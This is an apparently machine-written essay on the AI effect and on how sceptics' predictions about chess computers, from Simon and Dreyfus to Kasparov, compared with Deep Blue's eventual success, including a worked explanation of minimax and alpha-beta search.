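# Deep Blue, AlphaGo and GPT-2: what sceptics said machines could not do, and how the achievements were judged afterwards

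## The AI effect, moving goalposts and five kinds of sceptical claim

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. People discussing it often mention three systems. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in 2016. GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to assign probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, in a text) that OpenAI announced in 2019, could continue a prompt with paragraphs of fluent prose.

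In the popular story about such systems, experts said that no machine could do a task, or that only a truly intelligent one could, and then said, after a machine did it, that the task had never needed intelligence. Bailey's *Reframing the "AI Effect"* quotes a version that the technology writer Kevin Kelly gave in Wired in 2014. Kelly wrote that people once would have said that only a superintelligent AI could drive a car or beat a human at chess, but that they called each feat mechanical after machines succeeded. He was writing before AlphaGo and GPT-2, but others have told much the same story about them.

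If the story is true, no achievement would ever satisfy the sceptics, and their current doubts deserve little weight. But Kelly's sentence is about what "we would have said", with no named speaker or date, so nobody can check it as it stands. It may still be a fair memory of the general mood.

### Where the idea comes from

Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) made famous the best-known statement of the AI effect, a "theorem" of the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. According to Tesler, this is a misquotation. In his *CV*, he dated the remark to about 1970 and gave the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The correction rests on his memory, though the remark was his own. His version defines intelligence rather than AI, which is a bigger difference than it looks.

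The famous version of Tesler's remark is about a research field whose successes stop being counted as part of it. Reading printed characters was once a core problem in AI. Software that does it later became a standard office product, and people stopped calling it AI. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about what reading requires. Tesler's own version is about how people see themselves. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Only this second tendency has much bearing on whether sceptics judge machines fairly.

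Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016) reproduces the other often-quoted line, from the historian Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979). It says that each time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" answered that it was not thinking. McCorduck disagreed with the chorus, but held that whether smart computers really think depends on what counts as thinking. The answer is no for anyone who insists that thinking happens only inside a human skull, and yes for anyone who counts making difficult judgements and acting on them. On the website Edge, McCorduck called the definition of "thinking" a social issue and not a scientific one, and suggested that the old question had faded because the intellectuals who took their identity from their intelligence had grown too old to press it. If so, opinion shifted partly because different people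 were taking part in the debate.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had another explanation, which does not involve wounded pride. He observed in 2002 that once people understand a system, they tend to regard it as "just computation". Alan Turing (1950) had noticed the same reaction. He wrote that describing how a machine might do some supposedly human thing makes little impression, because people think the method, which has to be mechanical, is "really rather base". In a 1948 report he had also remarked that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

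A more technical definition makes the effect look less like a bias. In *AI Evaluation*, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2016) credits the idea to McCorduck and writes that people often stop considering a task an AI problem once a machine has solved it "without full-fledged intelligence". If a task turns out to be solvable without much intelligence, it is right to stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo traces the oddity to how the field is defined. Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, called AI the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. A machine can fully meet that definition without having any intelligence, since the definition only covers what the task requires of a human.

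The classic statements disagree about what the AI effect is and why it happens. They also share a weakness with Kelly's version, since none of them identifies a particular critic who said one thing before a success and another after it. Psychologists have since run experiments on the tendency, but an experiment on the public cannot show whether a given sceptic of chess computers shifted position.

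### Shannon's dilemma

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saw the problem coming before any computer had played a full game of chess. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, a paper he first presented in March 1949, gave four reasons for starting with this game. Three of them are practical: the rules and the goal are sharply defined, the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, and the discrete structure of chess suits a digital machine. The other is that people generally consider skilful chess to require "thinking". A machine that played well would therefore force us either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". (The word "further" suggests that he thought some restricting had already gone on.)

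It helps to write the argument out:

1. Skilful chess requires thinking.
2. This machine plays skilful chess.
3. So this machine thinks.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Once the machine is beating strong players, the second premise is hard to deny, so the first has to go. Shannon described this as narrowing the concept of thinking, but a sceptic can also keep the concept unchanged and decide that they were wrong about chess, a possibility he did not mention. Bailey's account of Deep Blue is an example. In that account, people had assumed that the only way to play chess really well was the human way, which draws on many abilities at once, until a machine played superbly and could do nothing else.

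These two moves are difficult to tell apart from the outside, because both lead people to say "chess doesn't need thinking after all". Either can be called reclassification, which is a change in what people say a task requires after a machine has done it.

Turing's 1950 paper predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". But in a 1952 radio discussion, he described people who accept what a machine can do but wouldn't call it thinking. Between them, Turing and Shannon had described both responses decades before Deep Blue.

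This is a reason to be careful about accusing sceptics of bad faith. A person who reclassified chess in 1997 was choosing one of the two options that Shannon had published in 1950. Some of the specific complaints are just as old. Shannon wrote in Scientific American in February 1950 that the chief weakness of the kind of chess machine he had in mind was that it would not learn by its mistakes. A later critic who faulted a chess program on that ground was applying an existing requirement, although it might have been new for that critic.

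Moving the goalposts is a narrower charge than reclassification. It means replacing one's own standard after a machine has met it, without admitting that the first standard was wrong. To support the charge, one needs to know what the person originally said, because "machines can't do that" can mean several different things.

### Five kinds of claim

The examples below are invented, and they all concern a robot that repairs mechanical watches.

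| Kind of claim | Invented example | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Present-state:** no existing machine can do it | "No robot today can repair a watch." | A robot that could already do it on the day of the remark |
| **Timing:** the feat lies a stated number of years away | "Robots are thirty years away from repairing a watch." | Success long before the thirty years are up, or no success well after them |
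| **Method-bound:** a particular kind of program cannot do it | "A robot that replays fixed movements will never repair a watch." | A robot of that particular kind that repairs watches |
| **Conditional:** any machine able to do it must also have something else | "A robot that could repair watches would need general intelligence." | A robot that repairs watches and lacks general intelligence |
| **In-principle:** no machine of any kind could ever do it | "No machine will ever be able to repair a watch, however anyone builds it." | Any machine that repairs watches, at any date |

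A later success does not refute a present-state claim, but an old remark about the machines of its day is easy to misread as a prediction. For example, Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree read this as a statement about the machines built or planned at the time, and treated it as an open question whether some machine could in principle think for itself. Turing agreed with Hartree. He thought that the Engine, given enough storage and speed, might in a sense have had this ability, but that Lovelace had no evidence to encourage her to believe it.

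People also move from one kind of claim to another without noticing, as when they treat the limits of existing machines as limits on all possible machines. Turing collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, learning from experience or enjoying strawberries and cream. People usually offered no support for these objections. Turing suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen in their lives, each useless outside one narrow purpose. He thought many of the limits came from the very small storage capacity of those machines.

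Somebody who makes a timing claim, such as "thirty years", concedes that the thing can be done. If it happens in ten, the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress, perhaps badly, but never called the feat impossible. Optimists make timing claims too, and Turing's is a model of how to make one. His imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for human in typed conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

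Shannon's chess paper contains a method-bound claim that still holds. A machine could in theory play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation to the end of the game, but this would take far too long. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 10³ possibilities for one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ variations for a game of 40 moves. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Winning chess programs have not refuted this claim, because they did not use that method. Method-bound claims become hard to test when the sceptic never specifies the method, because any machine that succeeds can be dismissed as a different kind of machine.

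Conditional claims are the most awkward of the five because refuting one requires showing both that a machine can do the task and that it lacks the further quality the task was said to require. If that quality is general intelligence, one can test the machine on other tasks. If it is "thinking", the parties disagree about whether the machine lacks it, which is Shannon's dilemma again. Shannon himself analysed an old conditional claim. Edgar Allan Poe had argued that a famous chess automaton must have a person hidden inside it because it sometimes lost. He assumed that a real machine able to win at all could be made to win always. Poe was right about the hidden person, but his assumption about machines was wrong.

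Bailey proposes to treat the AI effect as a series of failed conditional claims, in which people thought a task would require strong AI (a system with human-level intelligence or better) but weak AI (a system for one narrow job) turned out to be enough. This seems right for chess, because Deep Blue could do nothing else. Bailey also holds that each such discovery implies nothing about progress towards strong AI, but that follows only if the system really was narrow. If solving a task were itself taken as proof that a system is weak AI, no achievement could ever count against Bailey's view.

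A claim that machines cannot do something in principle is the easiest to refute, because one machine that does it is enough. The popular story of moving goalposts depends on sceptics having made in-principle or conditional claims. If they made claims of the other kinds, there is little contradiction between what they said before an achievement and how they judged it afterwards.

### Four questions for each sceptic

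A fair verdict on any particular person then depends on four questions:

1. Did this person state the standard in advance?
2. What kind of claim was it?
3. What did the success refute?
4. Did the person afterwards admit the error, or quietly change the standard?

Showing that someone moved the goalposts requires dated statements in that person's own words. If one philosopher says in 1965 that chess requires insight, and another says in 1997 that chess is only calculation, they disagree, but neither has changed position. A whole profession can therefore look inconsistent even when every member has been consistent. The chorus McCorduck describes may be an example, but we can't tell from her description which of its members, if any, changed their views.

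Suppose a watchmaker called Lind had published the conditional claim from the table in 1990, that a robot would need general intelligence to repair watches. In 2010 a company builds a robot that repairs watches by photographing the movement, matching the picture against a large stored library and trying the listed fixes one by one. It can do nothing with a broken music box. Lind then writes that watch repair is just matching pictures, and that the real test is designing a new watch.

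Lind did state a conditional standard in advance, and the robot refutes it by doing the repairs without general intelligence. Lind never said that no robot would ever repair a watch, so the headline "expert called it impossible" would be false. The answer to the fourth question depends on what else Lind wrote in 2010. If Lind wrote "I thought this took general intelligence, and I was wrong", that admits an error, and Lind is then free to propose a harder test. If Lind wrote "Nobody serious ever thought this took intelligence", that is moving the goalposts. Lind's opinion of the robot is the same in both cases and may well be correct, because the charge is about how Lind treated the earlier claim.

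Suppose that a second watchmaker, Okafor, first wrote about robots in 2010 and also said that watch repair is just matching pictures. Okafor had set no earlier standard, so the questioning stops at the first question. Okafor could still be wrong about watch repair, but showing that would require an argument about what the work involves, and quoting Lind would not help.

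## What was said about chess computers before Deep Blue

Most sceptics of chess computers were answering optimists. The most influential optimists were Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In a 1958 paper on their own chess program, they wrote that if someone devised a successful chess machine, that person would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This idea is popularly attributed to the sceptics, but Newell, Shaw and Simon expected the machine to succeed.

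### Simon's ten-year forecast

On 14 November 1957, Simon told the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He made three other predictions for the same period: a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions with much of the surrounding argument.

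Simon admitted that he had few examples to go on. One program could find proofs of mathematical theorems, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Predicting from these that a program would win the world title within ten years was a huge extrapolation. He made it because he thought researchers had already begun to work out how to program intuition, insight and learning, which had looked like the hard part.

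This was a timing claim, and it failed. The ten years ran out in November 1967 with no machine anywhere near the title. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, dates Kasparov's defeat to 11 May 1997, so Simon was wrong by almost thirty years. (He didn't mind. In Rapaport and Simon's 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he wrote that he would make the same predictions again.)

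Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, objected to Simon and Newell's forecasts within months. His *Letter to the Editor* (1958) opened with mock advice to prophets never to make negative predictions. According to Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958), he thought the forecasts incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount, Simon had told his audience that there were now machines that think, learn and create, and one of Bellman's complaints was that it was irresponsible to use such words of machines without defining them. This complaint leaves open what machines might do. His mock advice was also shrewd, because a single machine can disprove a prediction of "never", whereas an optimist who misses a deadline can ask for more time.

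### What Dreyfus claimed in 1965

People often name the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as the man who said that computers could never play chess. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), which RAND published in December 1965, quotes Simon's four predictions near the beginning and then compares them with the results up to then.

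A chess program written by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. They had themselves called the play of the three best-known programs mediocre. Dreyfus concluded that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and pointed out that a computer was supposed to be world champion in two years.

The sentence about amateur chess described the chess programs of the time, and it was roughly true. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues wrote in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that the first program to play like an average tournament player appeared in about 1966. "Even amateur" may have been a little harsh, since Dreyfus himself had quoted a description of two "passable amateur games" that an IBM program played in 1957.

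Dreyfus also had a theory of why the programs were bad. He took a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud, which Simon had used as evidence that people search for moves much as programs do. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works through ways to attack it. Dreyfus agreed that computers could do the second step, which he called "counting out", but he was interested in how the player noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers well under a hundred positions before a move, so the player can't have found the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, which the player never examines one by one, make some part of it look promising or dangerous. He called this "zeroing in".

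A chess program that cannot focus on promising moves must examine every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead. Programmers usually dealt with this by adding heuristics, rules of thumb for discarding most moves without examining them. Dreyfus objected that every heuristic anyone had found either discarded some good moves or left too many to examine.

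He then generalised. In a table near the end of the paper, he divided intelligent activity into four areas and gave a verdict on each:

| Area | Games | Other examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Associationistic** | Memory games | Word-by-word translation with a mechanical dictionary | Programmable |
| **Non-formal** | Riddles | Translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
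| **Simple formal** | Nim, checkers | Reading a typed page | Programmable |
| **Complex formal** | Chess, Go | Recognising complex patterns in noise | Amenable "to only a small extent" |

Dreyfus reserved the hopeless category for activities like using language and did not put chess in it, but he still expected very little of chess computers. In his summary he wrote that significant developments in the non-formal and complex formal areas would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

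This claim is about digital computers, not about what machines could do in principle. Dreyfus thought that some physical device could do these things, and that the human brain was one. The distinction made little practical difference, because every AI researcher in 1965 was using digital computers, and he was telling them that they would get almost nowhere with chess.

Two passages on chess point in different directions, and a reader who has seen only one of them will get him wrong. In the milder one, Dreyfus argued that because heuristics discard some moves unseen, there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He then said that for a finite formal game like chess this was "only a practical objection", since a machine could in principle calculate out the whole maze. (Shannon's arithmetic had already shown how little practical comfort that offered.)

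Dreyfus was harsher about programs that use heuristics, and here he did describe a limit in principle. Such a program has to score positions, which requires a definition of, for example, "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is coming. Some of those factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He thought that if the programmer defined each factor separately, the machine would play crudely, but if the programmer tried to take everything into account, the program would go round in a loop and be unable to play at all.

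It was a mistake to infer crude play from crude scoring. Deep Thought, which Hsu and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, scored a position by adding up separately weighted terms, a method Dreyfus had dismissed. Its builders thought its scoring was worse than that of the best commercial chess machines. It still beat grandmasters, because it searched far enough ahead to find many of the dangers that its scoring missed.

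In a footnote to his classification, Dreyfus observed that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, in checkers, logic, pattern recognition or chess, the ones without had done as well or better. He meant this as a criticism of Simon's project, whose programs were supposed to think somewhat as people do. It was also a reason to expect that the best chess program might not think like a person. He doesn't seem to have drawn that conclusion, though the chess evidence was weak, since the program without heuristics played on a six-by-six board and none of the programs played well.

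He left the question slightly open, writing that only experiment could settle how far cleverer programming and faster machines might extend what computers could do. But he thought the recent slowdown suggested computers were close to their limit, and towards the end of the paper he said that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

### MacHack and Papert's reply

By 1967 Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, had a program called MacHack that played respectable tournament chess. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher there, arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus later described himself in print as a rank amateur, so his loss bears directly on his 1965 sentence. An AI newsletter reprinted the game with that sentence as its only comment.

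Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, reports that Dreyfus indignantly replied that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. Papert asked whether it was a mere statement of fact or one "with an intention and a significance". He also joked that "no program can" might mean either that no such program exists or that none could possibly exist.

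Dreyfus's sentence was accurate, since it was only about the programs of 1965. But Papert was right about how Dreyfus had used it. The paper's main evidence that digital computers were close to their limit in chess was the weakness of existing programs, and that evidence was worth little if a much better program could appear within two years on the same kind of computer.

Papert pressed the point by asking whether MacHack counted as a "significant development". If Dreyfus said no, because it wasn't world champion, his boundary for what machines could do lay above the play of most humans, and it was unfair to call researchers deluded for hoping to reach ordinary human competence. If he said yes, he had been wrong about chess, and he had used the same kind of evidence to draw the boundary everywhere else.

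Papert also criticised the distinction Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had classed checkers as simple formal partly because, he wrote, a program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. This is badly wrong. A typical checkers position has about seven legal moves. Even with five, looking twenty moves ahead gives 5²⁰ sequences, or nearly 10¹⁴, and a computer that examined one every microsecond would need well over a year to choose a single move. So a checkers program can't examine every possibility either. The number of sequences n moves long grows roughly as 7ⁿ in checkers and 30ⁿ in chess. That difference is large, but it is one of quantity, and a faster machine can make up for some of it.

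Papert thought Dreyfus's central failing was ignoring the question of computing capacity. Even if the early programs had failed because their tasks were too big for the computers, he wrote, one could still ask what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. That turned out to be an excellent question. Papert exaggerated slightly when he charged that Dreyfus never considered it, since Dreyfus had mentioned faster machines, but only in one sentence.

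Part of the quarrel was about honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping quiet about his program's failures and then publishing a 1962 article that suggested the chess prediction had almost come true. Papert answered that the article was about something else, a set of rules that helped human players find mating combinations. He added that only four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon had called chess programs mediocre in print, in a paper that Dreyfus himself had quoted. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus on most points, and his memo is abusive in places, but his case here is fairly clearly the stronger one because anyone can check the dates.

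Papert also predicted how people might dismiss a strong chess machine. However well it played, they could say that it wasn't intelligent because somebody had programmed it. If it learned, they could say that it had done so only under special conditions, and they could keep adding requirements indefinitely. But he conceded in 1968 that a program that does just one thing well is nothing like an intelligent person. Critics who later called chess computers too narrow to be intelligent were using a standard that a fierce defender of AI had already accepted.

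### Did Dreyfus say it was impossible?

Many later writers have thought that Dreyfus ruled out strong chess computers altogether. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that he said in his 1992 book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, that formidable chess-playing computers would forever remain science fiction. His 1965 paper makes no such claim about machines in general, and the line about calculating out the maze contradicts that claim.

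Dreyfus's later writings are no closer to it. The preface to Dreyfus (1972), *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. He was asking whether a digital computer would be enough. When the philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the book, Dreyfus protested in The New York Review of Books that Williams had taken him to be offering a proof of impossibility, which he had explicitly denied. *Mindless Machines*, an article he wrote with his brother Stuart in the 1980s, did claim that no program using rules extracted from experts would ever surpass those experts. That sweeping claim covered only one method, and the strongest chess machines of the time relied mainly on speed.

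Dreyfus complained decades later that he had lived for 35 years with the story that he'd said computers could never play chess. By his account, he had said from the beginning that chess was a formal game and that computers could, in principle, play it at world-champion level. He had indeed called chess a formal game from the beginning. His claim about world-champion play is a generous reading of one sentence about exhaustive calculation, and it omits his forecast that digital computers would manage chess only to a small extent. He did not call the feat impossible, contrary to what some people say, but his forecast was wrong.

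### Levy, Hearst and Hofstadter

In August 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Seymour Papert later joined the bet against him. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, by 3½ points to 1½. He lost to Deep Thought in 1989 by four games to none.

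Levy had named a standard and a date in his bet, and he was right about both, though people sometimes cite the bet as scepticism that machines proved wrong. The 1989 defeat came eleven years after the bet had expired. He was less careful in 1976, when he speculated that no program would become an international master (the rank below grandmaster) before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Hsu and colleagues reported that by the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 86 per cent in 14 games against international masters. Levy's phrase also closely resembles the one that The Wilson Quarterly attributed to Dreyfus. Someone may have mixed them up, though that is only a guess.

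Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, argued in the 1970s that programs could not reach the top without something like human pattern perception. Like Dreyfus, he was reasoning from how good human players seem to think, and his account was sensible as a description of people.

There was already some evidence against Hearst's view as a forecast about machines. Hsu and colleagues describe two camps of chess programmers, one trying to imitate human play and the other willing to use whatever worked on a computer. The second camp became dominant in the 1970s. Its members had found that each extra half-move of search depth (one move by one side) added about 200 points to a program's rating, on a scale where an average tournament player has about 1500. If that relation held, a fast enough machine would reach the top without perceiving anything. Nobody could be sure that it would hold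 at the highest ratings, so Hearst's view remained defensible until machines with very little knowledge of chess were beating grandmasters.

Douglas Hofstadter made the clearest conditional claim, that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also have general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked himself whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". He meant programs that only played chess. He thought there might well be more general programs that could beat anyone, but they would be as temperamental as people. If asked for a game, such a program might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

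Hofstadter argued that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in and take an overview of it. He thought a program with enough of that ability to beat everyone at chess could not be confined to a chessboard. This argument assumes that beating everyone takes real intelligence, which was the point in dispute. Hofstadter labelled the passage as speculation and warned that his opinions might change as he and the field learned more.

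In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, quotes Hofstadter's claim that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, and calls it "thoroughly disproved". Davis recalls that the claim seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight might be fooling him. He points out that Deep Blue could not answer a question like "What is checkmate?". His verdict was strictly speaking premature, because he was writing after the first match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, in 1996, which Kasparov won, and no program could yet beat everyone. But he was right about where things were heading. After Deep Blue won the second match, Hofstadter's claim could be true only if Deep Blue had general intelligence.

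Simon, Dreyfus, Hearst and Hofstadter disagreed about much else, but they all expected a champion chess program to need some counterpart of human insight. This was a natural assumption, since every strong player until then had been human. Simon thought programmers would soon supply that insight, Dreyfus thought digital computers couldn't have it, and Hofstadter thought any machine that had it would do more than play chess.

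### Kasparov's "No way" and the last forecasts

By the late 1980s, people mostly argued about when a machine would beat a grandmaster. In January 1988, according to Hsu and colleagues, a questioner at a Paris press conference asked Kasparov if any machine would do so before 2000. Kasparov answered "No way" and offered his advice to any grandmaster who had trouble with computers. Ten months later, the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in Long Beach, California.

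Deep Thought's builders were planning a successor that would examine about a billion positions per second. Hsu and colleagues quote a private message in which Kasparov accepted that such a machine might defeat most grandmasters, and added "But not Karpov and me!" (Anatoly Karpov was the previous world champion.) Kasparov argued that the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's particular weaknesses.

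Kasparov now conceded that the planned machine could beat other grandmasters, but made an exception for two players, including himself. This could look like moving the goalposts, though his earlier claim had been about grandmasters in general, not about himself. He also had some evidence, having easily won both his games against an experimental version of Deep Thought in October 1989.

The builders were too optimistic about their schedule in 1990, when the world champion was also too confident in himself. They thought their next machine would beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992", but it took until 1997.

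Even in 1996, it was hard to judge when computers would rival the best chess players. After Kasparov won that year's match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his introductory class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. McDermott (1997) recounted this in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, after the rematch, and wrote that he and many others had been proved wrong. He worked in the field and had just seen the machine play, so his mistake suggests that such errors need not come from hostility to AI or ignorance of it.

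The table below lists the main claims and their outcomes. None of the people listed said that championship chess was impossible for every kind of machine.

| Who | Date | Claim | Kind | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Timing | Wrong; a computer first beat the champion in a match after almost forty years |
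| Newell, Shaw and Simon | 1958 | A successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect | Conditional | Wrong; Deep Blue could only play chess |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | No program can play even amateur chess | Present-state | Roughly true then, out of date by 1967 |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Digital computers can handle chess only to a small extent | Method-bound | Wrong |
| Levy | 1968 | No program will beat him in a match within ten years | Timing | Right; he won in 1978 and lost in 1989 |
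| Hearst | 1970s | Programs need human-like pattern perception to reach the top | Conditional or method-bound | Wrong |
| Hofstadter | 1979 | Only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone | Conditional | Wrong |
| Kasparov | 1988 | No computer will defeat a grandmaster before 2000 | Timing | Wrong within ten months |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Their next machine may beat the champion as soon as 1992 | Timing | About five years too early |
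| McDermott | 1996 | Computers are many years from challenging the best humans | Timing | Wrong the following year |

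## How Deep Blue beat Kasparov and which predictions that refuted

Deep Blue chose its moves by a method that Shannon had outlined in 1949. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored each position where it stopped, and worked backwards from those scores to choose its move. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chess chips, explained the steps in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999).

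### How a chess program chooses a move

Suppose a program has three legal moves, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, so +1 means the program is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn.

| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1, +3, +2 | +1 |
| B | −2, +6, +4 | −2 |
| C | 0, +5, +2 | 0 |

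The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each move's value is the lowest score in its row. Move B could lead to +6, but only if the opponent blunders. The program plays A because +1 is the highest of the three values. This procedure is called minimax. A deeper search repeats the same two steps, taking the highest value on the program's turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

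Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as plain minimax while scoring fewer positions. After scoring A at +1, the program scores the first reply to B at −2. It can skip the other replies to B, because the opponent can already hold B to −2 or less. The first reply to C, which gives 0, rules out C in the same way, so the program scores five positions instead of nine. The saving depends on the order in which the program searches the moves. If the replies to C had come up as +5, +2, 0, it would have had to score all three. With good ordering, a program can search about twice as deep as with plain minimax, but with the worst ordering it saves nothing.

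The scores come from an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing the game to its end. A program that could search every line to the end would need only three scores, for a win, a draw and a loss. Real programs have to stop much earlier, so they estimate who is ahead by counting pieces and adjusting for features like an exposed king.

A program can misjudge an exchange if its search stops partway through. Hsu and colleagues gave the example of a program that looks exactly eight half-moves ahead and finds a line in which it has won a knight for a pawn. If the opponent can win the knight back on the next move, the gain is not real, but the program will still choose that line. Quiescence search reduces this problem by following captures beyond the normal limit until the position is calm. Hsu cites an early measurement in which it helped as much as searching everything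 four half-moves deeper. It usually multiplied the number of positions by only two to four, whereas four more half-moves could multiply it by a thousand.

Hsu added another refinement, called singular extensions, after a 1986 tournament in which two programs had played into long forced lines whose outcome neither had calculated. Singular extensions make the program look further ahead wherever it finds only one good reply. For example, a player about to lose a trapped bishop tends to have fewer good replies as the loss approaches, so the program searches such lines to the end. In one game this allowed the computer to announce mate within 19 moves.

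### What more speed was supposed to buy

Hsu and three fellow graduate students had tried out most of this on Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions per second and performed at a rating a little above 2600. They estimated that each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions by about 38, the number of legal moves in a typical position, or by about 6 with alpha-beta pruning. (Six is roughly the square root of 38, as one would expect if pruning doubles the depth.)Together with the gain of about 200 rating points per half-move, these figures are enough for a forecast. In 1997 Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, some 267 times as many as Deep Thought. If *d* is the number of extra half-moves that this buys, then

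6^*d* = 267, so *d* = log 267 / log 6 ≈ 3.1.

At 200 points each, that comes to about 620 points and a rating of roughly 3220. The same calculation reproduces the rating of 3400 that Hsu and colleagues forecast for a planned machine that would examine a billion positions per second. They put 3400 at 500 points above Kasparov's record, which put him at about 2900 on their scale. By this rule, the 1997 machine should have been about 320 points stronger than Kasparov. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage scores about 86 per cent, or five points out of six, but Deep Blue scored three and a half.

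The forecast applied only "if the observed relation holds", and there were good reasons to doubt that it would. The relation had been observed in programs of the 1970s, the best of which barely reached a rating of 2000, and nobody could have tested it near 3,220. Searching further ahead may also help less once a program already finds most of what matters.

Another problem is that a human opponent can study the machine. In 1984 David Levy, who had won the bet described earlier, played four games against Cray Blitz, a program about as strong as he was. According to Hsu, Levy exploited its typical computer weaknesses and won all four.

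### The 1996 match

Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by four points to two. The machine was then about half as fast as it would be a year later, but by the same rule it would still have been nearly 250 rating points stronger than Kasparov.

Deep Blue won the first game. Popyack's eyewitness report, *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* (1996), records that Kasparov resigned at 6.14 p.m. on 10 February. No reigning world champion had previously lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov won the second game. Chess.com's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* describes the next two as peaceful draws, of 39 and 50 moves. In the fifth game Kasparov offered a draw at move 23, IBM's team turned it down, and he won. He then won the sixth easily.

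Three weeks later, Horgan (1996) interviewed the team in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* and asked why the rating forecast for 1992 had not come true. The project manager, Chung-Jen Tan, admitted that the project had taken longer than expected. Murray Campbell, who had worked on Deep Thought with Hsu, said that many people had misread a graph and that the prediction in the article came with "some very careful words". Campbell's defence is fair for the rating, but the team had also predicted that its machine would beat the champion.

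The score was level after four games, but Kasparov then found Deep Blue's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded from the defeat that speed alone "apparently didn't suffice".

### The machine that played in 1997

For the rematch, the team decided to put as much chess knowledge as possible onto each chip and make speed secondary. Its slides for the Hot Chips engineering conference describe a plan to include every evaluation term found in chess books and new terms for every known weakness of computers.

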